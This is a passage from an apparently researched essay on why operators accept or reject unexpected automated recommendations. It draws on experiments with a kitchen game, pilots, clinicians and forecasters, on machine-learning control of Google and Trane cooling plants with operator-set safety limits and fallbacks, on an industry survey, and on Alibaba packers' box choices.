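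The tip "Server should cook once" resembles the matching advisories in the Shannon experiment, since players who saw no tip had the server cook once about as often as players who were advised to. The kitchen result is more striking in one respect, because the players rejected the better tip, whereas the Shannon controllers may have rejected some of their colleagues' solutions because those solutions were a little worse. But the kitchen experiment did not hold quality fixed, and the two tips were closer in quality than one would guess from the compliance figures. Lee and Sinchaisri point out that a player can finish in 35 ticks with the server cooking once, only one tick slower than the best time.

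Compliance with the algorithm's tip roughly doubled over the four rounds. This would be evidence that the tip's quality mattered if players came to follow it because they saw good results. But compliance rose for every tip, including the cruder program's, so part of the increase may have come from general practice at the game. The players' comments suggest that some did follow the tip because of its results. One had ignored the tip as counterintuitive and then wrote, "I had trouble, so I tried it and came out ahead."

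### Why players did not use the tip

Lee and Sinchaisri read the comments of the 247 players who had seen the algorithm's tip. Some treated it as a rule and planned everything else around it. Others took it as a hint to use the server more at the stove, without counting how often. A third group tried it as an experiment, and many ignored it at first because it made no sense to them.

Several obstacles that players described had little to do with trust. One player asked whether chopping counted as cooking, and another lost track of how many burgers the server had cooked. Others accepted the tip but couldn't fit it into a plan, because it specified how often the server should cook but not when. One complained of losing bonus pay while trying out the tip.

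Some players gave the tip a fair trial and got a bad result. One followed it in the first round without the chef and needed 41 ticks, then dropped it and finished each remaining round in 38. The tip was correct, but this player had done better without it. When an action works only in combination with others, a person can test it honestly and reach the wrong conclusion.

To measure these obstacles, the researchers had 60 new participants play with the algorithm's tip and answer questions about it. About two thirds agreed that at some point they had not adopted the tip because it was counterintuitive. Before the second, third and fourth rounds without the chef, these participants were less likely to say they intended to follow it, with correlations of about −0.3. The strongest correlation, −0.46, was between having had bad results with the tip and intending to follow it in the third of those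 rounds. Participants answered the questions about obstacles after the game, so a bad result may have led some of them to remember the tip as stranger than it had first seemed.

In the first two of the four rounds, participants' stated intentions did not significantly predict whether the server cooked twice. Compliance must therefore have been low partly because some people meant to follow the tip and failed. In a log of accepted and rejected advice, they would appear to have rejected it.

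The tip also helped some players who rejected it. Among participants who first thought it was probably flawed, 57% of those who planned to try it anyway agreed that it had shown them ideas they would otherwise have missed, as did 47% of those who did not plan to try it. One player in the earlier experiment ignored the tip for two rounds and took 38 ticks each time, then used it and finished in 36 and 34. Lee and Sinchaisri suggest that a tip can draw attention to an option that the person later explores in their own way. The evidence is mostly self-reported, but it means that a single rejection may be a poor measure of whether advice was useful.

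In the kitchen experiments, players did not know of any machine behind the tip, had no boss to blame them, and risked less than a dollar a round. Many still rejected good advice, so rejection does not require fear of blame or dislike of machines.

### Pilots and finished recommendations

In the kitchen experiment, the tip was on the screen from the start of the round, but advice in live operations often arrives while the operator is already working on the problem. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied how the form and timing of help affect airline pilots who have to divert to another airport because they can't reach the planned one.

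The experiment compared two kinds of software. One waited for an emergency and then recommended up to three airports. The other ran throughout the flight, listing nearby airports and highlighting possible problems such as a wet runway, but gave no recommendations. Thirty-two professional pilots each flew three scenarios in a simulator. Eight had the recommendations, eight had the continuous support, eight had both, and eight had a plain table of the same airport data, which they could open once the emergency began.

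In one scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not take into account that other Hamburg-bound flights were heading there and it was running out of room. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, as did four of the eight with continuous support, three of the eight with both kinds of help, and one of the eight with the plain table. Only the recommendation group differed significantly from the plain-table group, and groups of eight are too small to establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations.

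The recommendation of Hanover was wrong but hardly unexpected, since many pilots would have thought of that airport first. That may be why so few looked for a problem with it. Three pilots in the recommendation group set the software's suggestions aside and thought of their own options. Two of them remembered the traffic, and nobody else in the group did.

The researchers designed another scenario so that pilots would dislike the recommendation. A passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Four pilots consulted beforehand had said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife, so the researchers had the software recommend Casablanca, which was closer. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. The recommendation can't have surprised many of them, so the scenario is weak evidence of how pilots treat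 surprising advice. To be sure that advice is unexpected, researchers need to know what each person would have done without it, which is why the air traffic researchers recorded every controller's own solutions first.

Finished recommendations did not save time compared with continuous support. In the heart attack scenario, pilots who had both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those who had only recommendations, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. According to Zhang and colleagues, many pilots with both had already picked out Casablanca during normal flight in case of an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw only the recommendation had to work backwards from it to check it. The same correct advice can thus take more or less effort to check, depending on what the person already knew.

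Interruptions reduced this benefit. In a scenario with an engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine before they chose an airport. By then the aircraft had moved, and they had to reorient themselves somewhat before they could use what they had prepared.

A few pilots were surprised that the software had not recommended the airport they favoured. They removed or relaxed the criteria they thought unimportant to see whether it would then recommend that airport. Those who succeeded took this as confirmation, but it was weak evidence for their choice because they had changed the criteria until they got the answer they wanted. The one pilot who could not get the software to recommend the favoured airport responded better, by thinking further about the decision.

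Eleven of the 32 pilots rejected the idea of recommendations or found them unhelpful, while 17 found them helpful or asked for them. All accepted the highlighted hints in principle. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes an earlier study in which eight pilots discussed similar designs. They said they wouldn't trust such a system blindly, but they also refused to question each recommendation, because the added burden would outweigh the system's help. According to Zhang, a finished recommendation adds a second task because pilots must review the machine's answer as well as make the decision.

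### Recommendations and summaries in trauma care

Recommendations fared better in a study of emergency medicine. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment with 35 clinicians from six American health systems, all but one of them doctors. Each worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. A voice reported the findings for about a minute and a half, and the clinician then had 30 seconds left to answer.

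In three cases the clinicians had no AI support. In another three, a display summarised the patient's condition as the report went on. In the other six, the display also recommended for or against each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, and made nine of each clinician's 12 recommendations correct. They warned participants that the system could make mistakes but did not say how often.

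When clinicians saw both summaries and recommendations, their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI. Summaries alone made no significant difference compared with no AI, but they were also not significantly worse than summaries with recommendations, so the study does not establish how much the recommendations added.

Timing may explain why recommendations did less harm here than in the pilots' Hanover scenario. Clinicians saw them after hearing the whole case, and most had already answered by then. One emergency doctor said that a recommendation that conflicted with their own view was useful even when wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think." A surgeon found such conflict "discomfiting".

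The clinicians' answers also allow a small test of the strong claim that the quality of advice makes no difference. When clinicians had already chosen the wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they corrected their answer in 15 of 66 decisions (23%). When they had the right answer and saw a wrong recommendation, they gave up their answer in only 2 of 31 decisions (6%). They therefore gave way more often to good recommendations than to bad ones, although all of the recommendations contradicted them. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers placed all the wrong recommendations in borderline cases, so the two sets of cases were not equally difficult.

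In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had finished the case before the recommendation appeared, and so did not reject it. A hospital that compared recommendations with treatments could still easily count some of these decisions as rejections.

Twelve participants said they had ignored the AI's recommendations. Several thought the advice lacked nuance, since many factors can affect a decision in an emergency. Others did not trust it because it could be wrong and they knew nothing about how the system had been trained. One surgeon said that many of these decisions rest on values, not data, and that knowing how colleagues had trained was a reason to trust them that did not apply to the AI. Even a record of high accuracy might not fully answer this objection, because it concerns the source of the advice.

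Participants also worried that ignoring such a system in a real hospital might make their team distrust them or expose them to legal action. One junior surgeon expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says." Fear of blame would then push people towards accepting odd advice. The experiment could not measure how strong that pressure is, because nobody in it faced such consequences.

### Telling good surprises from bad ones

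The trauma study based its comparison on only a few dozen decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) offers much more data on the same comparison, from a reanalysis of ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included deciding whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was fake and whether a defendant would be arrested again. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

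When the AI contradicted a person, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. If the strong claim were true, these figures would be equal. They differ, but builders of automation might think they are equal because people rejected most of the AI's contradicting answers in both cases.

This resistance made them less accurate. By the researchers' figures, the AI was right in roughly 62% of disagreements, so someone who always gave way would have been right in 62% of these cases and someone who never did in 38%. The participants' mix of accepting and rejecting advice works out to about 52%. They used some knowledge of which advice was good, but were too reluctant to change their minds given how accurate the AI was.

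Berger and colleagues propose a different procedure, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In the reanalysis, this second person agreed with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, about twice the rate at which people gave way to correct advice, but also in 53% of disagreements where it was wrong. Overall, the procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

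The comparison suggests that people find it harder to accept an AI's answer, good or bad, when it contradicts them. This fits the idea that people resist advice more once they have made up their minds. It doesn't prove that commitment is the cause, because the second person also judges the case afresh and never has to weigh a machine's opinion against their own.

These datasets classify advice only as agreeing or disagreeing with the person. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how strongly the advice contradicted what a person believed. Their 377 American participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person was over 21. An AI then said whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time, compared with 61% for the participants'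 first estimates.

The most surprising recommendations had the largest effect on average, so surprise did not simply make people dismiss advice. Participants who were nearly certain shifted their judgments more than unsure participants when the AI contradicted them, and hardly at all when it agreed.

One of the simplest models that Kovach and colleagues tested fits the averages well and shows how this can coexist with frequent rejection. If the recommendation agrees with a person's view, their estimate stays the same. If it contradicts their view, the new estimate is

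*w* × (old estimate) + (1 − *w*) × 50%,

and the value of *w* that fits the data best is 0.44. Take someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a person is over 21. After the AI says "over 21", the model puts their new estimate at 0.44 × 10% + 0.56 × 50%, or about 32%. Someone who started at 40% moves only to about 46%. The first person has changed their mind four times as much, yet both still think that the person in the photograph is probably under 21. If they had to accept or reject the recommendation, both would reject it.

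Participants left their estimate unchanged about 79% of the time, so some of the large average movements must come from a minority who moved a long way. However, the experiment separates two effects of surprise that cannot be distinguished in a record of overrides. An operator who rejects an unexpected action may still be much less sure of their own judgment than before.

### Algorithm aversion and the value of control

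Research on why people refuse automated advice often starts from algorithm aversion, a term from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a person's. Those who had seen the model at work, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

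Algorithm aversion is a reaction to errors that people have seen, which makes it different from rejecting an action because it is surprising. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to choose a forecaster for a series of future cases, not to judge a single odd forecast that might be right. Their experiments therefore can't show how surprise affects people's decisions when quality is fixed. In practice, the two reactions may reinforce each other, because an operator may remember an odd but correct action as an error.

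The same three researchers reported a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were considerably more likely to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and their own forecasts became more accurate as a result. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Having some control seems to have mattered more than how much, because more room to adjust should have attracted more people if they mainly wanted to bring the forecast closer to their own expectation.

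Adjusting advice works well for a forecast or an aircraft heading, where a small change usually has a small effect. It works less well in the kitchen game, where a player who changes the tip from two burgers to one has returned to the familiar strategy and can no longer achieve the best time. Many decisions in live operations are also all-or-nothing, such as whether to run or stop a pump.

People do not reliably discount advice just because it is labelled as coming from a machine. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2022), Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues gave more than 1,100 online participants equivalent suggestions labelled as coming from an AI or from a group of people. Whether participants paid attention to the advice depended on which source they thought was better at the task. When they did pay attention, they used the advice in much the same way under either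 label. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that members of the public gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm. Professionals who made forecasts for work gave algorithmic advice less weight than the public did, which made them less accurate.

That last result is a reason for caution in applying the others to operators, who are also experts in their task. But it fits the small air traffic study in which controllers accepted nearly everything under both labels. Experiments on labels usefully hold the quality of the advice fixed by changing only its supposed source. They can rule out a general prejudice against machines, but they provide little evidence about surprise because they do not vary how unexpected the advice is.

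### Following bad advice

Operators can also accept bad advice. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), by Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten historical patient cases for signs of an approaching emergency. The experiment tested three kinds of AI assistance, which combined predictions and explanations in different ways. With all three, participants did better when the AI was most correct and worse when it was most misleading.

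A misleading prediction could therefore pull people away from judgments they would have made correctly without it. Anyone who rejected all unexpected advice, good or bad, would have been safe from this. The experiment used cases chosen to cover good, mediocre and poor AI performance, so it can show what happens when the AI fails but not how often it would fail on a ward. It also doesn't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of quality, because a misleading prediction may have contradicted what one participant thought and agreed with what another already suspected. Errors that agree with a person's suspicions are harder to catch.

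People overrely on AI more when decisions are difficult. In an experiment in Zhang's thesis, 200 people read short biographies and guessed each subject's profession with an AI's help. The AI explained how the text had influenced its answer. These explanations reduced overreliance when the decision was easy, helped less as decisions became harder, and tended to increase overreliance in the hardest cases. Someone who has no idea of the answer can't judge whether the explanation supports it. This is close to Bainbridge's objection that operators cannot properly check a machine whose decisions are beyond them. It may also be why the same person can reject good advice on a familiar problem and accept bad advice on an unfamiliar one.

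People also check less as they get used to a system. In another of Zhang's experiments, 47 participants made 50 such guesses, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Over time, both groups agreed with the AI more often, decided faster, and accepted more of its mistakes. Tiredness from a long session can't fully explain this, since the breaks did not prevent it. If operators respond the same way, the air traffic researchers' plan to begin with familiar advice and gradually depart from it has a further weakness, because operators could be checking least carefully by the time the advice starts to differ from their own judgment.

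## Cooling plants run by machine learning

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators and online experiments, where a bad decision harmed nobody. Since 2016, machine learning has also been used to choose settings for working cooling plants. At first staff carried out its recommendations, and later it controlled the plants directly. Good and bad surprises are easier to tell apart in a cooling plant than in most workplaces, because meters soon show whether a change saved energy. The drawback is that most accounts of these systems come from the people who built them.

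### Chillers, towers and setpoints

A large cooling plant moves heat out of a building through two loops of water. Cold water in the first loop circulates through the building and takes up heat from the air. A chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, transfers that heat to the second loop, called the condenser water. This water carries the heat to cooling towers outside, where evaporation removes it. In cold weather, some plants can cool the water without running the chiller's compressor.

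A setpoint is a target value for equipment to reach, such as 44°F (7°C) for the water leaving a chiller. In most plants, a program of fixed rules determines the setpoints and which machines run. Engineers write these rules from experience and basic physics.

The best settings are hard to find because the machines affect one another. Lowering the condenser water setpoint makes the cooling towers use more power but the chillers use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the amount of heat to remove and the number of machines running. Even a simplified plant with ten pumps, each with ten possible speeds, has ten billion possible combinations. An operator therefore has no complete list of good settings to check an unusual one against.

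### Google's recommendation system

Before 2016, Google had a simpler machine learning tool that suggested small changes, such as adjusting water temperatures. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*, the company did not intend at the time for such tools to take over managing any data centre.

Google's data centre team and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built the next system, which Evans and Gao (2016) describe in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*. Neural networks trained on past sensor readings predicted how efficiently the site would use energy under different settings. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could avoid recommending settings that would break the plant's limits. The researchers switched the recommendations on and off at a live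 data centre and reported that cooling used 40% less energy with them on. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised this figure because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

Jim Gao, the engineer who proposed the project, described an early trial at a site in Iowa in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. Gao had helped design the site's cooling system and was one of the people who knew it best. When he and the plant operators looked at the AI's choices, they thought, "There's no way this is right." They tried them because they had already made the trip, and energy use fell sharply.

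These operators thought an unexpected action was wrong but tried it anyway. Trying it carried little risk because the settings stayed within the staff's existing temperature and equipment limits. A bad choice would probably have wasted some electricity rather than overheated the servers. The operators also had the system's co-creator standing beside them, which most operators do not. Gao now runs Phaidra, which sells similar systems, and the interview does not cover how many odd recommendations turned out to be bad.

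*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators said they had learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment instead of less. This can save power even though it can look wasteful, because the power that a fan or pump draws rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed can move about as much air as one at full speed for about a quarter of the power.

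The same operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gao recalls that they grew tired of checking their email for new instructions about every 15 minutes. That would be 96 checks a day, and if each set took three minutes to read, consider and enter, the work would fill nearly five hours a day.

These operators responded to the effort by asking whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work, not by asking for less automation. This supports the earlier objection that effort alone cannot explain refusal. According to ZME Science (2018), Joe Kava, Google's head of data centres, said that engineers already trusted the system when it took control. They had been able to see whether its unfamiliar advice worked. The air traffic researchers' plan to start with familiar advice would not provide such evidence.

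### Direct control within operators' limits

By 2018, the system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predict how possible combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software chooses the combination that should use the least energy while staying within safety limits. It sends the instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them and carries them out.

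The cloud software therefore checks the instructions against a list of safety limits defined by the operators, and the local control system then checks them against its own. The software also discards any action whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence. If the software still breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to its fixed rules.

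Operators who set limits of this kind decide in advance which temperatures or pump speeds the plant can tolerate, and software checks every action against those limits. They don't have to judge whether each odd setting the system recommends is better than the usual one, which can be very hard when billions of combinations are possible. Bainbridge had argued that operators can judge only whether a computer's decisions look acceptable, and here they define what counts as acceptable. If the limits are right, an unfamiliar action within them may waste energy but should not endanger the servers.

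The fallback to fixed rules also eases another problem that Bainbridge described, because an operator who distrusts the system can switch it off without suddenly having to run the plant by hand.

Google gave up some of the possible savings to make the system safer. Gamble and Gao write that they restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Some software teams now give AI agents more authority in similar stages.

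Google reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency, compared with performance before AI control, grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, and attributed the rise to the growing amount of training data. Its graph does not establish this, because it shows performance over the trailing twelve months and the system had been in control for less than a year. If the earliest averages included months before the launch, the line would have risen even if the system had never improved. Comparisons with past years also mix the effect of the software with changes in weather and equipment. Electronics Cooling (2018) observed that much of Google's data remained unpublished.

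The system continued to surprise the staff. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data centre operator, said it was "amazing" to see it use winter conditions to make the water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. During a tornado watch in the Midwest, the system changed a plant's settings in a way the operators found counterintuitive. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) reports that closer scrutiny showed the change was right for saving energy in those conditions. The brief report does not say how long this took or whether the operators left the new settings in place meanwhile.

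Both stories end well, and Google had reason to publicise such cases. They show that operators can come to accept unfamiliar actions, but not how often they do. Fuenffinger, whose employer published the comment, had also worked extensively with the system.

### The Trane trials

DeepMind and Google later tested a related controller with Trane, which makes cooling equipment and building control systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two sites, one a university plant that cooled several campus buildings and the other serving a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

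The controller had twelve settings to choose, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps running. Every five minutes, it generated up to 100,000 possible combinations that satisfied fixed limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each combination and the sensor readings it would produce. For a reading with an upper limit, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building, the controller kept a combination only if

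average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit,

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. A spread of 0.3 degrees gives 44.8 and the combination stays in, but a spread of 0.8 gives 45.3 and the controller discards it. The more the networks disagreed, the more room the controller left.

The controller usually chose the remaining combination of settings with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for the spread of the predictions. But 5% of the time, it counted uncertainty in a combination's favor and picked a promising one that it had little data on. At 288 decisions a day, that is about 14 deliberate experiments daily. It needed these experiments to learn because the old rules had used the same settings so often that the records contained little about the alternatives. An operator who looked into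 one of these actions might correctly conclude that it was not the best choice available, although it was useful for improving later choices.

To measure the savings, the researchers alternated daily between the controller and Trane's existing rules at each plant for three months. They discarded data from the first two hours after each switch so that one day's settings would not affect the next day's results. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the limits on sensor readings about as often as the rules did. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the savings over an ordinary plant might have been larger.

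Alternating the two methods by day gave stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, because it produced results from both under similar conditions. Operators usually prevent this comparison when they override the system. The alternating days could not show whether any single odd setting had been worthwhile.

### What the building managers had to do

The researchers had the controller predict average power use over a fixed horizon of 15 minutes, partly because they expected facility managers to find this easier to understand than discounting. Discounting is common in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the controller, and gives later results less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, energy used an hour ahead counts for 0.99¹², or about 89%, of its full value, and energy used a day ahead for about 6%. The researchers also had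 technical reasons for using a fixed horizon, and the paper does not report whether it helped managers understand the system.

Setting limits took much more of the managers' time. The final list had 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings. The managers could easily tell when something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some limits depended on values a manager had picked, and others combined several changing measurements in one formula. Luo and colleagues call the process error-prone and time-consuming.

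Sometimes the limits contradicted one another and left the controller with no permitted action. At other times they were so tight that both the controller and the old rules broke them. The researchers also found several cases where the controller would have chosen the same action as the old rules, but the limits prevented it. They worked with Trane to relax these limits. An operator who saw only the odd action the controller took instead might have blamed the software rather than the limit people had written.

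Operator-set limits move much of the work of judging unfamiliar actions to the period before the system starts, when people have more time but must imagine situations they have not yet seen. Even with limits in place, the managers expected the controller to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks, although the plant produced only about 300 new data points a day.

### Taking back control

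The old rules ran each plant by default, and the controller could take over only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. The research team and the provider of the building management system could also switch the controller off if they were "uncomfortable with its recommendations", and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

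Discomfort was thus enough to justify an override, without proof that the action was wrong. But Luo and colleagues do not report how often anyone used this option, how long people spent investigating unfamiliar settings, or whether the settings that worried them would have worked. The organisations that could switch the controller off had also developed and tested it together, so their patience is a poor guide to how a building's own engineer would react at night.

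The appendices describe two kinds of setting that could easily have made operators uncomfortable. One was colder condenser water. The old rules kept the water's temperature setpoint constant, while the controller varied it and chose a lower one on average. Someone watching only the cooling towers would have seen them use more power for no apparent benefit, but the chillers used less and total energy use fell.

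At one plant, an action by the controller looked like a breach of the limits. The water supplied to the building could be no warmer than 45°F, but the controller learned that it could give a chiller a setpoint of 47°F. The chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the main sensor used to check the limit, so when the chiller's sensor showed 47°F, the main sensor showed 45°F. The old practice of setting the chiller to 45°F had produced water that measured 43°F on the main sensor, which was colder than necessary.

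Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and by the main sensor it was. But when two sensors disagree, an operator can't tell from the readings alone which one is wrong. If the main sensor read too low, the water was warmer than the limit allowed. An engineer who rejected the 47°F setpoint and asked for a calibration check would have acted sensibly, even if the setting proved correct. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Here the unexpected setting was a visible sign of a sensor problem, which an operator who simply accepted the setting would have missed.

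Overrides helped reveal data problems during the trials. The researchers discovered some of these problems only because they were monitoring the controller closely or saw that the plant had automatically returned to rule-based control.

### Less work and fewer chances to notice

When Google's operators entered recommendations by hand, they saw each change before it happened. Direct control removed that step, and with it their chance to notice something strange. A controller with twelve settings and a five-minute cycle can issue up to 3,456 values a day, too many for anyone to read. Operators could therefore be surprised less often even as the controller takes more unexpected actions.

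These are close to the conditions that Woods and Sarter blamed for automation surprises in cockpits. An operator may learn of a change only when a pump speeds up or a temperature drifts. In *The intelligent loop*, an analysis for the data centre advisory organisation Uptime Institute, Talib (2025) lists reduced awareness of the plant's state among the risks of leaving cooling decisions to opaque software. Talib adds that without explanations, operators may restrict AI to giving advice or disable the automation.

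The limits catch dangerous actions even when nobody is watching, but they miss actions that are safe and wasteful, as well as mistakes in the limits themselves. Staff may also learn less, because they cannot learn from changes they do not notice. Operators discovered the benefit of sharing the load across more machines while they were still carrying out the advice themselves.

Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by regularly comparing the controller's choices with those of the old rules. Operators could similarly review the day's largest departures from normal practice instead of approving every change, if the savings and the faults they found justified the time. In the trials, the developers made these comparisons, so a plant without a research team would need to assign someone to do it.

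People also need practice for the times when automation cannot help. In the interview *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, Pellerzi, an engineer who builds Google's data centres, says that Google deliberately shuts off real equipment to see what happens. In one exercise, staff treated a routine refuelling of the generators as an emergency and found that it took much longer than they had calculated. Exercises like these are one answer to Bainbridge's worry that operators lose the skills they need to take over, though Pellerzi was not discussing the cooling software.

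### Recent deployments and reluctant operators

The use of machine learning to control cooling has spread beyond Google. Talib reports that Meta uses AI to adjust water temperatures and coordinate chillers and pumps, and that Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre has cut costs by 11% to 15% with a reinforcement learning controller. DeepMind and Google also used reinforcement learning in their test with Trane. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14% to 21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from another reinforcement learning system in a working data centre. Gao says the drug company Merck has let Phaidra's software run the cooling at a vaccine factory in Pennsylvania for more than two years, with savings of 16% in the first trial at one of its plants. None of these reports counts the actions staff rejected.

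The newest announcements include software that leaves the decision with people. According to Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure*, the operator Aligned Data Centers adopted Phaidra's product Prism in September 2026. *Semantic Blindness* (Singh and Levstik, 2026), a Phaidra conference talk, presents Prism as an assistant that helps staff find and troubleshoot problems. Phaidra sells separate agents for optimising the plant, and in March it announced a liquid cooling project with CoreWeave and Applied Digital. These are a vendor's announcements, with little information about how the people on shift have responded.

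In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked 613 data centre owners and operators which decisions they would allow a properly trained AI system to make.

| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints within set ranges | 35% | 31% |
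| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed uses | 6% | 9% |

Fewer than a third of the survey's respondents would let AI adjust setpoints, even within predefined ranges. Operators may need such limits before they accept unfamiliar actions, but the limits are not enough for most of these respondents. The survey cannot show how much the limits help, because it had no question about the same control without them. With samples of this size, the fall from 35% to 31% could be due to chance.

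The answers are also mostly about systems the respondents have never used. Donnellan and colleagues write that few organisations have experience with AI built for data centres, and that opinions probably reflect reports about chatbots and errors in office software. The survey did not specify a type of AI, so a refusal could reflect worry about a chatbot inventing an answer or about a cooling controller.

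Organisations with experience are slow to publish it because they fear helping competitors. Donnellan and colleagues expect this reluctance to last longest for the most unorthodox applications, which are also the most likely to surprise an operator. The resulting shortage of public examples slows adoption, so fewer people can supply new ones. Vendors also report limited interest. In Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026), 37% of equipment and service providers offered AI features, with cooling among the most common uses. Another 38% had no plans to offer any, and low customer demand was one of their main reasons.

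## Box choices in Alibaba's warehouses

In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order, but packers can use a different box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. By comparison, the Shannon controllers rejected 34% of their advisories. Published accounts of the cooling systems do not give the number of actions that staff rejected.

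According to Singapore Management University, Alibaba's logistics company, Cainiao, developed software to reduce packaging waste by recommending a box based on the items' product category, dimensions and weight. Mathematicians call this kind of task a bin packing problem. *A Novel Bin Design Problem and High Performance Algorithm*, a 2018 paper by Zhang, Hu and colleagues at Cainiao, describes the classical version, in which every item is treated as a rectangular block and the goal is to use as few boxes as possible.

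Sun and colleagues report that switching boxes made packing slower. In *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, a lecture that covers the study, Imdahl (2023) says packing took 50% longer and about three quarters of the switches were to a larger box. In 100,000 packages, that would be about 5,800 switches, including about 4,350 to larger boxes. The 50% probably overstates the delay that switching itself causes, because awkward packages are slow to pack in any box.

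### Better information and awkward packages

Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure. In an "information deviation", the packer has information the software lacks and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or won't follow the instructions exactly.

Suppose an order contains a boxed set of glasses measuring 20 × 20 × 10 cm and a jumper listed as 30 × 25 × 6 cm. The small box measures 30 × 20 × 15 cm inside. If the jumper were a solid block, it would be too wide for the small box, so the software prescribes a larger one. But the packer can see that the jumper is soft and saves cardboard by tucking it around the glasses in the small box, which is an information deviation. Everything fits because the two items have a combined volume of 8,500 cm³ and the small box holds 9,000 cm³.

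Another order contains four rigid cartons, each 15 × 10 cm at the base and 12 cm high. The software prescribes a box with a 25 × 25 cm base and a height of 12 cm. The cartons fit only if the packer arranges them like the blades of a pinwheel, each at right angles to the next, with a small gap in the middle. Most people would probably start by putting two cartons side by side, facing the same way, which leaves room for a third but not a fourth. After a minute of rearranging, the packer takes a larger box. This is a complexity deviation. The prescription was feasible, but the packer lost time and used more cardboard.

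Whether a packer switches to a smaller or larger box is the main clue to the reason. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) recounts that the software did not account for items that fold or compress, so packers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it prescribed. If everything fits safely in a smaller box, the packer has found a better solution. Sun and colleagues hypothesised that packers switched to larger boxes to save themselves effort, at the expense of time and cost. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an Olin Business School article about the research, says workers might depart from the instructions for packages such as those with many items or unusual shapes.

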